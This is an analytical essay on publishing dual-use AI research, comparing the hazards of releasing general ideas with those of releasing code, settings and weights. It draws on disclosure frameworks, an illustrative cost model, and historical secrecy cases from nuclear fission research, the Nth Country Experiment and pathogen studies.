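# Ideas versus Working Details in the Publication of Dual-Use AI Research

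## What an AI paper discloses

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. Software that clones a voice can dub a film into another language, but it can also let a caller impersonate a company's chief executive. Programs that search for security flaws and models that write persuasive text also have both kinds of use. People who review AI papers for conferences, journals or the authors' own laboratories therefore sometimes have to ask how someone could misuse a paper.

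Refusing to publish research has considerable drawbacks. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that openness spreads the benefits of research and lets researchers build on one another's work, while restriction can leave control with a few wealthy groups. Publication can also help people defend against attacks, a benefit that Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, weigh against the help it gives attackers. A reviewer who worries about misuse may therefore favor publishing the finding without the details that would let a stranger repeat it.

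Some researchers withhold working details without being asked. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports its finding but restricts access to the worm's implementation. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which studies how easily AI search engines can be manipulated, includes its measurements but omits the templates for generating content. It argues that defenders need the measurements, whereas manipulators can already buy the know-how.

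Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out four levels of disclosure: full public release, public release with sensitive prompts, weights or attack details redacted, access for vetted outsiders only, and delayed release. The levels are modeled on the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data but withhold the synthesis route.

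Deliberate withholding is still uncommon, even where the case for it looks strong. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) audited 54 papers that introduce AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Of these, 39% released their code, and another 11% printed the offensive prompts without the full code. Only 7% withheld the code or restricted access to it on security grounds. The remaining 43% did not mention availability, so a reader cannot tell whether their code was left out through caution or neglect.

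Authors also leave things out for reasons unrelated to misuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that researchers often omitted the models, data and code needed for a straightforward replication. Such omissions have since become less common. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences, and found that the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. A reviewer who asks for code to stay private is now asking for an exception to normal practice, which was hardly the case ten years earlier.

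### Six layers of disclosure

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a team has found a way to store photographs in a tenth of the usual space, with no loss that a viewer would notice. In its paper, the team can stop at any of six layers of disclosure.

At a minimum, an AI paper discloses a possibility proof, which is the knowledge that someone has achieved the result. A press notice with the score and a few sample images would disclose as much. A rival learns nothing about the method from this, but knows that the goal is reachable and has a score to measure its own attempts against. That may be enough for a manager to decide whether to fund two years of work.

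The next thing a paper discloses is the concept, which is the general idea of how to do something, without the specifics needed to do it. Here the concept is to leave fine texture out of the file, storing only a coarse picture and a one-line caption, and have a neural network fill in the grass, hair and brickwork when somebody opens it. A rival who knows this can drop all other approaches, but still has to do the engineering, which may be a lot of work.

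The method description sets out the components and how they fit together. One network squeezes the photograph into a short code, a language model writes the caption, and a second network rebuilds the picture. Training adjusts both networks to make the following sum as small as possible:

R + aD + bT

R is the size of the file, D is the difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones, and T is a penalty for texture that looks artificial. The numbers a and b set how heavily each kind of error counts. The rival no longer has to design the system, but still does not know which values of a and b to use.

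The layer of settings and data preparation supplies those values. It includes the hyperparameters, which researchers choose before training a model, such as the learning rate (how large a correction the model makes at each step) and the batch size (how many examples it processes at a time). It also covers which photographs the team used and which it threw away. The team would also mention here that training collapses unless b stays at zero for the first half of the run. A rival could discover that alone, after failed runs that each use computing time.

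With the prompts and code, the rival gets the exact instruction that makes the language model write useful captions and the programs that prepare the data, train the networks and measure the result. The rival no longer has to do most of the programming or risk misreading the paper and building something slightly different.

The last layer is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A rival who has the weights and a program to run them can skip training, so they need neither the photographs nor the computing budget. Shevlane and Dafoe's list of what researchers can publish adds one more item, easy-to-use tools. For the compression team, that would be a website where any visitor can upload a picture.

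By working details, reviewers mostly mean settings, data preparation, prompts and code. All the specifics that a reader needs to carry out the work can be called the recipe. Coakley and colleagues describe what happens when someone tries to repeat an experiment with part of the recipe missing. Without code or pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), the reader has to guess at ambiguous steps. Without the data, or the way it was divided for training and testing, the reader needs time and computing power to find a comparable set. A reader without the experimental settings has to search for them again, and one without details of hardware and software may get results that differ enough to change the conclusion if the original results were close. A reader with enough labour and computing power can overcome most of these problems.

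Developers do not always release the layers in this order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that most models called open source are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights but the developer withholds the training code and datasets. The glossary in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) also distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that the technical papers and model cards (short fact sheets about a model) that firms publish typically contain too little detail for anyone to replicate the model.

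The value of a layer depends on what the reader wants. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, separates access to a model from the components that help someone rebuild it, including the technical paper, the training code and settings such as batch size. Someone who only wants to compress photographs needs only the weights, while a competitor who wants to train a better compressor learns more from the settings and the code. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) concludes more generally that benefits and risks depend on which combination of components a developer releases.

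### Idea hazard and data hazard

The standard terms for the dangers of spreading ideas and of spreading details come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard is the risk from spreading specific data, and his examples are a pathogen's genetic sequence and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. He writes of an idea hazard: "A general idea, if disseminated, creates a risk ..."

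The compression paper shows how much lies between those definitions. Its concept is clearly an idea and its weights are data, but its method description is harder to place, because a formula with two unknown constants is more than a general idea and much less than a blueprint. Even concepts vary in detail, since "leave out the texture" is less specific than "leave out the texture and repaint it from a caption". *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) reflects this in its menu of things a researcher might release, which lists paper and concept as one entry with a "varying detail level". "Idea" and "detail" are best read as names for the two ends of a scale, so two reviewers who both say they approved the idea and struck out the detail may have picked different points on it.

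Different points on the scale also benefit different readers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a disclosure most helps readers who are skilled enough to apply it but could not have discovered it themselves, which they call the "Goldilocks zone". A strong scientific insight matters most to very capable groups that had narrowly missed it. Code matters more to weaker groups, because strong ones could work it out from the paper, and weights matter most to people who cannot afford the training. In the compression example, the concept helps a rival laboratory, the code helps a programmer with a modest budget, and the website helps a photographer who has never written a program.

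Ovadya and Whittlestone sort malicious users in much the same way. Ready-made software, which they call a product hazard, empowers people with minimal skill or weak motives, such as those who hack for fun. Models, training data and code empower people who have some technical ability but no access to good researchers. Their third category, which Bostrom also uses, is the attention hazard, in which publicity can alert someone who had never thought of using the technology, even if the code is withheld.

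### Reproduction and replication

Learning how much a withheld recipe mattered requires watching people work without it. Here, reproduction means obtaining a paper's result with its authors' code, and replication means obtaining the result, or an equivalent system, without that code. Many writers, including Coakley and colleagues, use the two words interchangeably. But a reader who gets the compression team's file sizes by running the team's programs has confirmed only that the programs work, while one who gets them from the method description has shown that they, at least, didn't need the code.

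In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, then excluded eight whose data or hardware they could not obtain. They spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22, without contacting its authors. They at least partly confirmed the results of six of the seven papers with public code and data, and five of the fifteen with only public data.

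The gap is wide, but the sample is tiny, and papers that come with code may differ in other ways from papers that do not. The team's results table lists lack of time among the causes for seven of the ten failures without code, so longer attempts might have ended differently. The team also did not attempt papers that came with neither code nor data, so its results do not cover the case where a reviewer has removed all the working details.

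### Two claims about where the danger lies

Approving a paper's idea but removing its details rests on what may be called the recipe claim, that the hazard of a paper comes mainly from its working details. People who write guidance often assume this. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) says that a team that believed it had built a conscious system should share what it learned but generally not publish the full technical details, since others who might mistreat such a system could then replicate it. Solaiman also rates the components needed for replication as high-risk, because people can adapt them to harmful uses.

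The opposing view, the reconstruction claim, is that a competent reader can work out the details once the concept is published. Bostrom held this of suitably prepared developers. Shevlane and Dafoe come close to it when they write that a range of actors may be able to recreate code or a model from a research paper, while very few outside the research community could have had the original insight. If this is right, reviewers are letting through the concept, which is harder to come by than the details. The main reason to doubt the claim is that reconstruction may require tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not convey. The need for that skill would also limit what a reader can do with complete instructions.

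The two claims can each be true for a different reader. An expert laboratory may need only the concept, while an amateur can't use the concept without the code. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which readers a reviewer fears and how much time and money those readers would spend.

Whether withholding details works also depends on its purpose. The most ambitious aim is to prevent replication, so that no outsider ever obtains the capability. That fails as soon as one group works out the missing details and publishes them, or someone leaks them. Solaiman reports that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose makers first offered only hosted access, leaked after 12 days.

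A more modest aim is to delay replication. Ovadya and Whittlestone report the objection that restriction is futile in the long run where incentives are strong or barriers are low. They also report the reply that slower spread still helps if it leaves time to build defences. How much a delay helps then depends on what defenders can do with it. A six-month delay is valuable if a fix takes three months, but it helps little if no fix exists.

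Withholding working details might also reduce the number of people who can use a capability, even if it doesn't delay experts. Ovadya and Whittlestone note, for example, that fairly good artificial faces had been possible for well over a year before websites let anyone produce them with a click. Until then, experts could make such faces, but people with no technical skill couldn't use them for fake accounts.

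A single successful replication by a strong team thus disproves prevention and puts an upper limit on the delay, but leaves the number of capable people almost unknown. No one kind of evidence covers all three effects:

- Historical cases from nuclear weapons and pathogen research let one follow a disclosure over years to its consequences. They are few, and governments with large budgets figure in many of them.
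- Language models that outsiders rebuilt after a company withheld the details come with dates and sometimes costs, so they are good evidence about delay. Failed attempts seldom reach print, which makes the odds of success hard to judge.
- AI papers in chemistry and biology with parts removed show where authors drew the line when they feared real harm, and in some cases whether others got past it.
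- Records of software vulnerabilities offer many cases, with dates for the public description and for the first working attack. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against carrying lessons from this field straight over to AI, because software flaws are usually easier to find than scientific results and easier to repair than the social habits that AI misuse exploits.
- Controlled experiments can keep the reader the same and vary how much of the paper that reader sees. They come closest to measuring what a single layer adds, but for safety they mostly use harmless tasks.
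- Surveys and publication guidance record what researchers believe and what institutions ask of them, which is evidence of how widely people hold the recipe claim and only weak evidence that it is true.

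## Theoretical arguments for guarding ideas or details

To misuse a research result, someone has to find out what to do and then do it. The recipe claim and the reconstruction claim differ on which step is the bigger obstacle. Reasoning alone can't settle that for every paper, but it can show what the answer depends on.

### The case for guarding the concept

Bostrom describes an adversary who must search through countless ways to do harm without knowing which would work best. Anyone who points out an effective one saves the adversary much of that search. In the compression example, knowing the concept might spare a rival laboratory eleven failed approaches, each taking months.

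Bostrom adds that a suitably prepared developer can then work out the details, and that the bare idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance such a developer needs. A prepared developer already has the staff, equipment and skill for the routine work and lacks only a direction. A government with an industrial base might qualify in the case of the bomb, but a private citizen would not. Many AI projects require less preparation, because the routine work consists of programming and rented computing power.

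*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle with several missing pieces. Any one piece is less hazardous when many others are still unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, because supplying it removes the most difficulty. By this test, a reviewer should guard the concept when it is the hardest piece. Often it won't be, and Lewis and colleagues say that the hardest piece may be tacit knowledge of a technique. With the compression paper, a reviewer might decide that much of the field had already thought of repainting texture, and that the hard part was learning to keep b at zero for the first half of training.

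Bostrom thinks that even showing that a result is possible can make a successful copy more likely, partly because it raises the amount worth spending on an attempt. Suppose a capability would be worth V dollars to a group that thinks there is a probability p that anyone can achieve it. If the group ignores every other risk, it should spend no more than p × V on the attempt. If V is $20 million and p is 5%, the limit is $1 million. Once somebody has achieved the result, p is close to 1 and the limit rises towards $20 million, although the group still has no idea how to proceed. It will also persist longer, since it can attribute a failed attempt to its own mistakes.

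That calculation overestimates small groups, however. When a company with a vast budget demonstrates a result, it proves that such a company can achieve it, but a team of five learns much less about its own chances.

Connor Leahy, who was helping to lead an attempt to rebuild OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, applied the argument to that model in an interview with Shevlane in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. He repeated a saying that the only secret of the nuclear bomb was that it was possible, and said the same was true of GPT-3. He said 99.9% of the damage was done the moment the paper came out, though the figure is rhetorical. His main complaint was about the scaling laws, which measure how much a model improves with more data, parameters and computing power. Readers could learn from that work which approach to pursue, as well as that it was possible to make progress.

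According to Shevlane, OpenAI staff took such worries seriously enough to delay the GPT-3 and scaling papers, though one of them told him that a delay of a few months didn't really count. He says laboratories put more effort into controlling models than insights because a company that hosts a model can see what its users do and cut them off. It can't withdraw an idea, and it can hardly predict what readers will do with one. But how easily a laboratory can guard something is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and Shevlane likens a critic's view of the laboratories' priorities to the joke about the drunk man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there.

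Guarding a concept can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the question of whether the American government leaked the secret of the hydrogen bomb by trying to suppress an outsider's drawings. Publicly renouncing a weapon can have a similar effect. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons useful and began its own programme.

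They conclude that imposing secrecy late can be counterproductive, because the dispute over whether to publish draws attention to the work. The argument for guarding a concept is therefore strongest before anyone outside the team has heard of the result. By the time a conference reviewer sees the paper, the researchers may already have given talks about it.

Secrecy about ideas also has a political drawback. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the information's benefits are so much larger. A reviewer who removes a paper's concept leaves its honest readers almost nothing to build on, while they lose little if only a learning rate is missing.

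### The case for guarding the details

People who would publish an idea but withhold its details often argue that others will find the idea anyway. If five groups are within a few months of it, keeping it secret achieves little. Lewis and colleagues point out that the strength of this argument depends on who the misusers are. If the danger comes from a few highly sophisticated groups, they probably know any easily discovered idea already, so publishing it mainly helps everyone else. But if it comes from many unsophisticated people, many of them would never find even an easy idea on their own.

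When someone claims that a secret is easy to rediscover, it also matters what published material they assume the rediscoverer can read. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out in autumn 1945 to publish an account of how the atomic bomb works. Gaylord Harnwell, the chairman of their department, wrote in its introduction that any physicist could have learned the contents by reworking the Smyth Report, the American government's official account of the bomb project, together with recent literature. Such a physicist would have had a published outline to work from. If Harnwell was right, the episode shows that experts can fill in missing details, which supports the reconstruction claim, but it is not evidence that they would have found the idea without the outline.

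A group that can find an idea independently can presumably write the code too, so removing the code from a paper won't stop it. Removing the code mostly stops people who would not have had the idea on their own. This is a further problem for reviewers who justify removing only the working details by arguing that others would rediscover the idea anyway.

The better argument for guarding details is that many would-be misusers lack skill, and details let them do without it. Lewis and colleagues observe that information can substitute for other resources, and is especially hazardous when it replaces a resource whose lack was holding malicious actors back.

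Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, extends the argument to details that are already public. Each citation or link makes them a little easier to find, so he deliberately omits citations from one paragraph of his article. He also warns that a single well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release a dangerous technical detail. A norm of guarding details therefore works only if almost everyone observes it.

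Opponents of guarding details reply that an amateur without tacit knowledge may get little from a recipe. Lewis and colleagues think this lack of tacit knowledge may be an important barrier to misuse in biology. The argument is weaker in AI, because a working program incorporates much of its developers' skill and other people can run it without understanding how it works. Skill still matters when the program has to run across hundreds of processors or when the user wants to change what it does.

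Another reply is that other people will supply the missing pieces. Shevlane describes how Microsoft released most of a chatbot called DialoGPT but left out the code that retrieves the model's answers, because the answers could be offensive. Without that code, users could get no text from the model, but those who found a substitute online had the whole system. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that papers published without code often prompt further work that makes the method easier to apply. They advise researchers to judge a paper by the methods likely to develop from it, and not to be much reassured by the weaknesses of the first version.

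### Weighing attackers against defenders

The arguments for guarding ideas and for guarding details mostly leave out the people a publication might protect. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework weighs these people's gains against those of attackers. It does not count economic growth, scientific progress and the other ordinary benefits of openness, which a reviewer has to add separately.

The assessment starts with whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by hearing of it from other attackers. A discovery that attackers share can serve many people. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that another team will soon publish the same thing, because every team in the field could say this and all of them would then publish. They say a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" For the same reason,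 they reject the excuse that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print.

A reviewer then asks whether attackers could use what they read. Attackers have to come across the paper, understand it, and obtain whatever it doesn't supply, which may be nothing or may be a large investment and years of experience. They can sometimes use defensive work for attacks, for example by studying a detector's design to evade it.

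The same questions apply to defenders. A paper that warns of a weakness is valuable if the system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about this one. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, its defenders probably already know about it. Defenders also need the skill to act on the paper, and publication does more good if it brings more people to work on a solution.

The last part of the assessment is whether a solution exists and how hard it is to put in place. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates then deliver the patch to users. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems of offices and hotels, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. There is hardly any remedy for nuclear weapons, and Shevlane and Dafoe remark that the blueprint of a uranium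 centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles the locks more than the software, because the weakness is hard to fix. A cloned voice can deceive an employee because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can adapt to it. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" reports that when articles written by its fake-news model, Grover, were filtered through a detector, those that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector first trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from general properties of the field and a few examples, so a reviewer can use their conclusion as a starting presumption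 but still has to look at the paper.

The framework can give different answers for different layers of a paper. Suppose a team has found a way to clone a voice from a very short recording. A bank that identifies customers by voice needs to know that this is possible, so that it can stop relying on voice. The possibility proof is enough for the bank, and the training settings would add nothing. A company that builds detectors needs much more, perhaps thousands of cloned samples or the model itself. A fraudster with no technical skill could do a great deal with the finished program but nothing with the concept alone. The recipe claim looks right in this case, provided that the detector company can get access privately. Publishing the result while holding back the program warns the bank and gives the fraudster little.

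The case for withholding code is weaker if the likely misuser is a well-staffed intelligence service. Such a service can write the program from the method description, so withholding the code delays it only a little, while small defenders without such staff are left without a working program. Shevlane and Dafoe note that missing code hampers low-capability defenders as well as low-capability attackers. A company like Facebook employs enough AI researchers to rebuild a method, or to have discovered it first, but a regional bank does not.

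Withholding details can also prevent defenders from learning that a danger is smaller than it seemed. Lewis and colleagues describe a case from 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise. Because there was no treatment yet, the researchers published without the toxin's genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement. This severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the organism, their tests contradicted the claims that the toxin was so different from known types and that antitoxins failed against it.

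Lewis and colleagues take this case as a warning against too much caution. The warning is fair, since others needed the missing detail to check whether the alarm was justified. But the correction came after the discoverers shared the organism with other laboratories, which is a much more limited step than publishing the sequence. The case is therefore evidence against keeping details from defenders, but weaker evidence on whether to publish them.

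### A cost model

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate when the idea matters more than the working details. The model is not based on any published study.

Let I be the cost of finding the idea and B the cost of building the system once the idea is known. If nobody publishes anything, an outsider has to pay I + B. If someone publishes the idea, the outsider pays only B. A published recipe includes the idea and also removes 90% of the building cost, which leaves 0.1 × B. The model also needs to say how many actors can afford each price. Let the number able to spend x dollars be

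N(x) = 10,000 × (20,000 / x)

Under this formula, the number of actors who can pay a given price falls tenfold whenever the price rises tenfold. For example, 10,000 actors can spend $20,000, and 1,000 can spend $200,000.

| Case | Nothing published | Idea published | Recipe published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard idea, cheap to build (I = $10 million, B = $200,000) | about 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Easy idea, costly to build (I = $50,000, B = $5 million) | about 40 | 40 | 400 |
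| Hard idea, building cost cut tenfold (I = $10 million, B = $20,000) | about 20 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

When the idea is hard to come up with but cheap to build, publishing it raises the number of capable actors about fiftyfold, from 20 to 1,000. A reviewer who approves the idea as harmless and removes the hyperparameters therefore gives up most of the protection. When the idea is easy but expensive to build, publishing it changes almost nothing, because anyone who can spend $5 million building the system can also afford the $50,000 needed to come up with the idea, so all the protection comes from withholding the working details.

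In general, publishing the idea multiplies the number of capable actors by 1 + I/B. If a recipe saves 90% of the building cost, adding it multiplies the number again by ten, so the idea has the larger effect whenever I is more than nine times B. Where most of the building cost is computing power, which no recipe supplies, the recipe might save only half. It would then double the number, and the idea would have the larger effect whenever I exceeded B.

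A reviewer can also count the actors added instead of comparing multiples. In the first case, the idea adds 980 capable actors and the recipe adds another 9,000, so removing the recipe still excludes most of the people who would have become capable through full publication. Whether those 9,000 matter more than the 980 depends on how many of them would do harm and how much harm one of them could do.

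Suppose that a single misuse would be a catastrophe and that each capable actor independently has a one in 1,000 chance of attempting it and succeeding. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 2% with 20 capable actors, 63% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 10,000. If publishing the idea raises the number of capable actors from 20 to 1,000, and publishing the working details raises it to 10,000, the idea adds most of the risk and withholding the details would prevent little of it. If each actor's chance is instead one in 10,000, the three figures are 0.2%, 10% and 63%, and the details add most of the risk. A reviewer who knew I and B exactly could therefore still get the answer wrong by misjudging how common malice is.

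Building costs also change. The last row of the table uses the hard idea again but cuts B tenfold, as AI systems that write and debug code might do. Now 10,000 actors can build from the idea alone, as many as could previously build from the full recipe. A reviewer who withheld the recipe to keep the number at 1,000 would lose that protection even if nobody published anything new. Releasing the recipe would still raise the number tenfold, to 100,000. The number able to start from nothing stays at about 20, because finding the idea still costs $10 million. If AI assistance also cut that cost tenfold, the number would rise to about 200.

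How much AI assistance lowers building costs has to be measured, but these costs have fallen before for other reasons. The idea behind GPT-3 was public, but the model was expensive to build. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* reports that an equally good model was openly released 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Cottier (2022), in *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, finds that the cost of replicating GPT-3 fell significantly over about two years, as processors gave more computing power per dollar and other groups published information and open-source software. Even so, only well-funded companies and collaborations had built such models. Lewis and colleagues advise judging a hazard by what building is expected to cost in future as well as what it costs at publication.

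The model's largest simplification is that money is the only barrier. Some skills are hard to buy at any price, particularly for a group that can't recruit openly. Such a group may have $200,000 and still be unable to build the system from the idea, so the model overstates how much publishing the idea helps it. A recipe might help this group by more than a factor of ten if it contains the missing skill, or not at all if that skill can't be written down.

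Money and intent may also be correlated, which the formula ignores. A rich government may want the capability but fear retaliation, while someone with $20,000 and a grudge may not. The model also leaves out timing and defenders. An idea that reaches 1,000 actors within a week, before anyone has a fix, is more dangerous than a recipe that reaches 10,000 actors after the fix is in place.

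## Historical cases from nuclear weapons and pathogen research

In early 1939, physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom, but not whether each split released enough new neutrons to split further atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved to New York, feared that a chain reaction would make a bomb possible and that Germany might build one first. He tried to persuade his colleagues outside the dictatorships not to publish the answer.

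### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the events from letters, telegrams and interviews. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University detected the new neutrons by March and asked the journal to delay its papers, although Fermi disliked secrecy. Leading British physicists promised their support. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had the same result, refused. Its members doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, and they thought a bomb was many years away. They also believed the news was already out, partly because an American news service had wrongly reported that researchers in Washington had made the discovery first.

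In April the French group published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true average is about 2.5). The paper contained no design for a reactor or a bomb, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George P. Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, some physicists wrote to the education ministry, and others independently wrote to the War Office. Weart says that the French results set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union too.

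Governments therefore acted on a paper that showed little more than that something was probably possible, much as Bostrom's argument about possibility proofs would predict. How long silence would have lasted is less clear. Joliot's group, like Fermi and Niels Bohr, thought it unlikely that anyone could keep such results from German physicists. The French also assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, but Weart finds that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. The usual excuse for publishing, that someone else is about to, was wrong here because the only other group with the result was willing to keep quiet.

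A year later, physicists in the United States did withhold a result. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon that industry already made in bulk, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got a figure low enough for graphite to work. Szilard asked them not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the group's administrative patron, eventually sided with Szilard, and the figure stayed secret.

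In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured much higher absorption in German graphite. The German project gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publication of the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If he is right, withholding one number achieved a great deal, even though German physicists already had the idea of a reactor.

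Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this story in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They translated the German reports and recalculated the wartime results with modern data. The figures below are in millibarns, a unit for how large a target an atom presents to a neutron.

| Estimate of absorption by pure carbon | Millibarns |
|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
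| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5, give or take 1 |
| American repeat measurement, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern value | 3.2 |

The withheld figure was close to the modern one, but Park and colleagues think this was almost certainly luck, because errors in the experiment pushed the result down. The German project already had the same number as a prediction, but had no measurement to support it. Bothe's figure was too high largely because his graphite contained an impurity that absorbs neutrons strongly, which the chemical analysis available to him had not detected. Wilhelm Hanle, at the University of Göttingen, found the impurity within a few months.

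When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but still rejected graphite, because it thought nobody could make carbon purer. Germany was short of coke, the raw material for graphite, and needed what it had for steel. The Americans also doubted graphite until they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42 and obtained the highest wartime priority for turning such material into graphite.

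These objections seriously weaken the claim that secrecy misled the German programme. If the American figure had appeared in 1940, Bothe's colleagues might have looked for impurities a year sooner, but they would still have needed the coke. An earlier start might have helped a little. A manager at Siemens, which made Bothe's graphite, claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer material in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect that he was thinking of a heat treatment, which would not have removed the impurity that mattered most.

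The American physicists also had trouble recognising which papers were dangerous. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. According to Weart, Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the same process but had not connected it with fission.

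The letter brought protests from as far away as Britain, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a committee that vetted fission papers before American journals printed them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject. To make this easier to accept, Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates, so that their authors would get the credit. But the committee could only protect ideas that somebody had recognised as dangerous, and two of the most revealing papers of 1940 came from researchers who had not recognised the danger.

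### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the American government ran the Nth Country Experiment to test how much protection secrecy about bomb design still offered (National Security Archive, 2025). The "Nth country" was whichever state might next acquire the bomb. In spring 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory expected the work to take one year, but it took three and ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test of the paper design.

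The laboratory took care not to give the team hints. The physicists had to avoid classified material, and they could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal an answer through a facial expression. They could use computers and the open literature. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States had used in 1945, partly because they found it more interesting.

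The State Department said in a notice that the result was a workable design, and James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told audiences the same. Dobson later recalled Frank saying privately that the bomb would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that the team's bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, if it worked at all. He points out that the government has blacked out the parts of the report that would settle the question. In the fragments that remain, Livermore's own reviewers say that their more advanced calculations disagreed with the team's, and that the team's confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Documents released since he wrote show that officials regarded the design as a success, but they don't resolve his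 doubt because they leave out the calculations behind that judgment.

Even if the design was good, the experiment supports only part of the reconstruction claim. Unlike the wartime designers, the team knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and it could draw on twenty years of published work on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. It therefore started with the concept and much of the method, and had to work out the rest. Its members were also unusually able. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank said he thought not, and placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

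The design is also a small part of what it takes to make a bomb. The report estimated that a plant to make the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year and several hundred employees to run it. Publication could not have reduced these costs, which made up most of B in the cost model above. A group without the plant could not have used even a perfect blueprint. For a state that could afford the plant, secrecy about the design probably delayed a bomb by a few years at most.

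### Mousepox, bird flu and botulinum toxin

The disputes in biology that Lewis and colleagues describe began after the researchers had done the work. In 2001 an Australian team looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers worried that someone might make smallpox resistant to vaccine in a similar way.

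After the team published its paper, people argued about whether it should have. The Australian government thought publication was safer, because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics replied that information about altering smallpox could only do harm. Other researchers at the team's institution said the result was predictable and nobody should have attempted the experiment. Some experts later credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough defence, and with prompting work on drugs against smallpox.

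Most of the alarm was about the concept, which would have remained in the paper even if an editor had removed the laboratory methods. The government's warning also depended on the concept, because scientists planning similar work needed to know what might go wrong, but not how the Australians had done it. Removing the methods might still have made the work harder to copy without weakening the warning much. If the result really was predictable, specialists could have thought of the idea without the paper, but that does not show that less expert readers would have. Lewis and colleagues say that a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so raising the alarm may need a stronger justification than usual.

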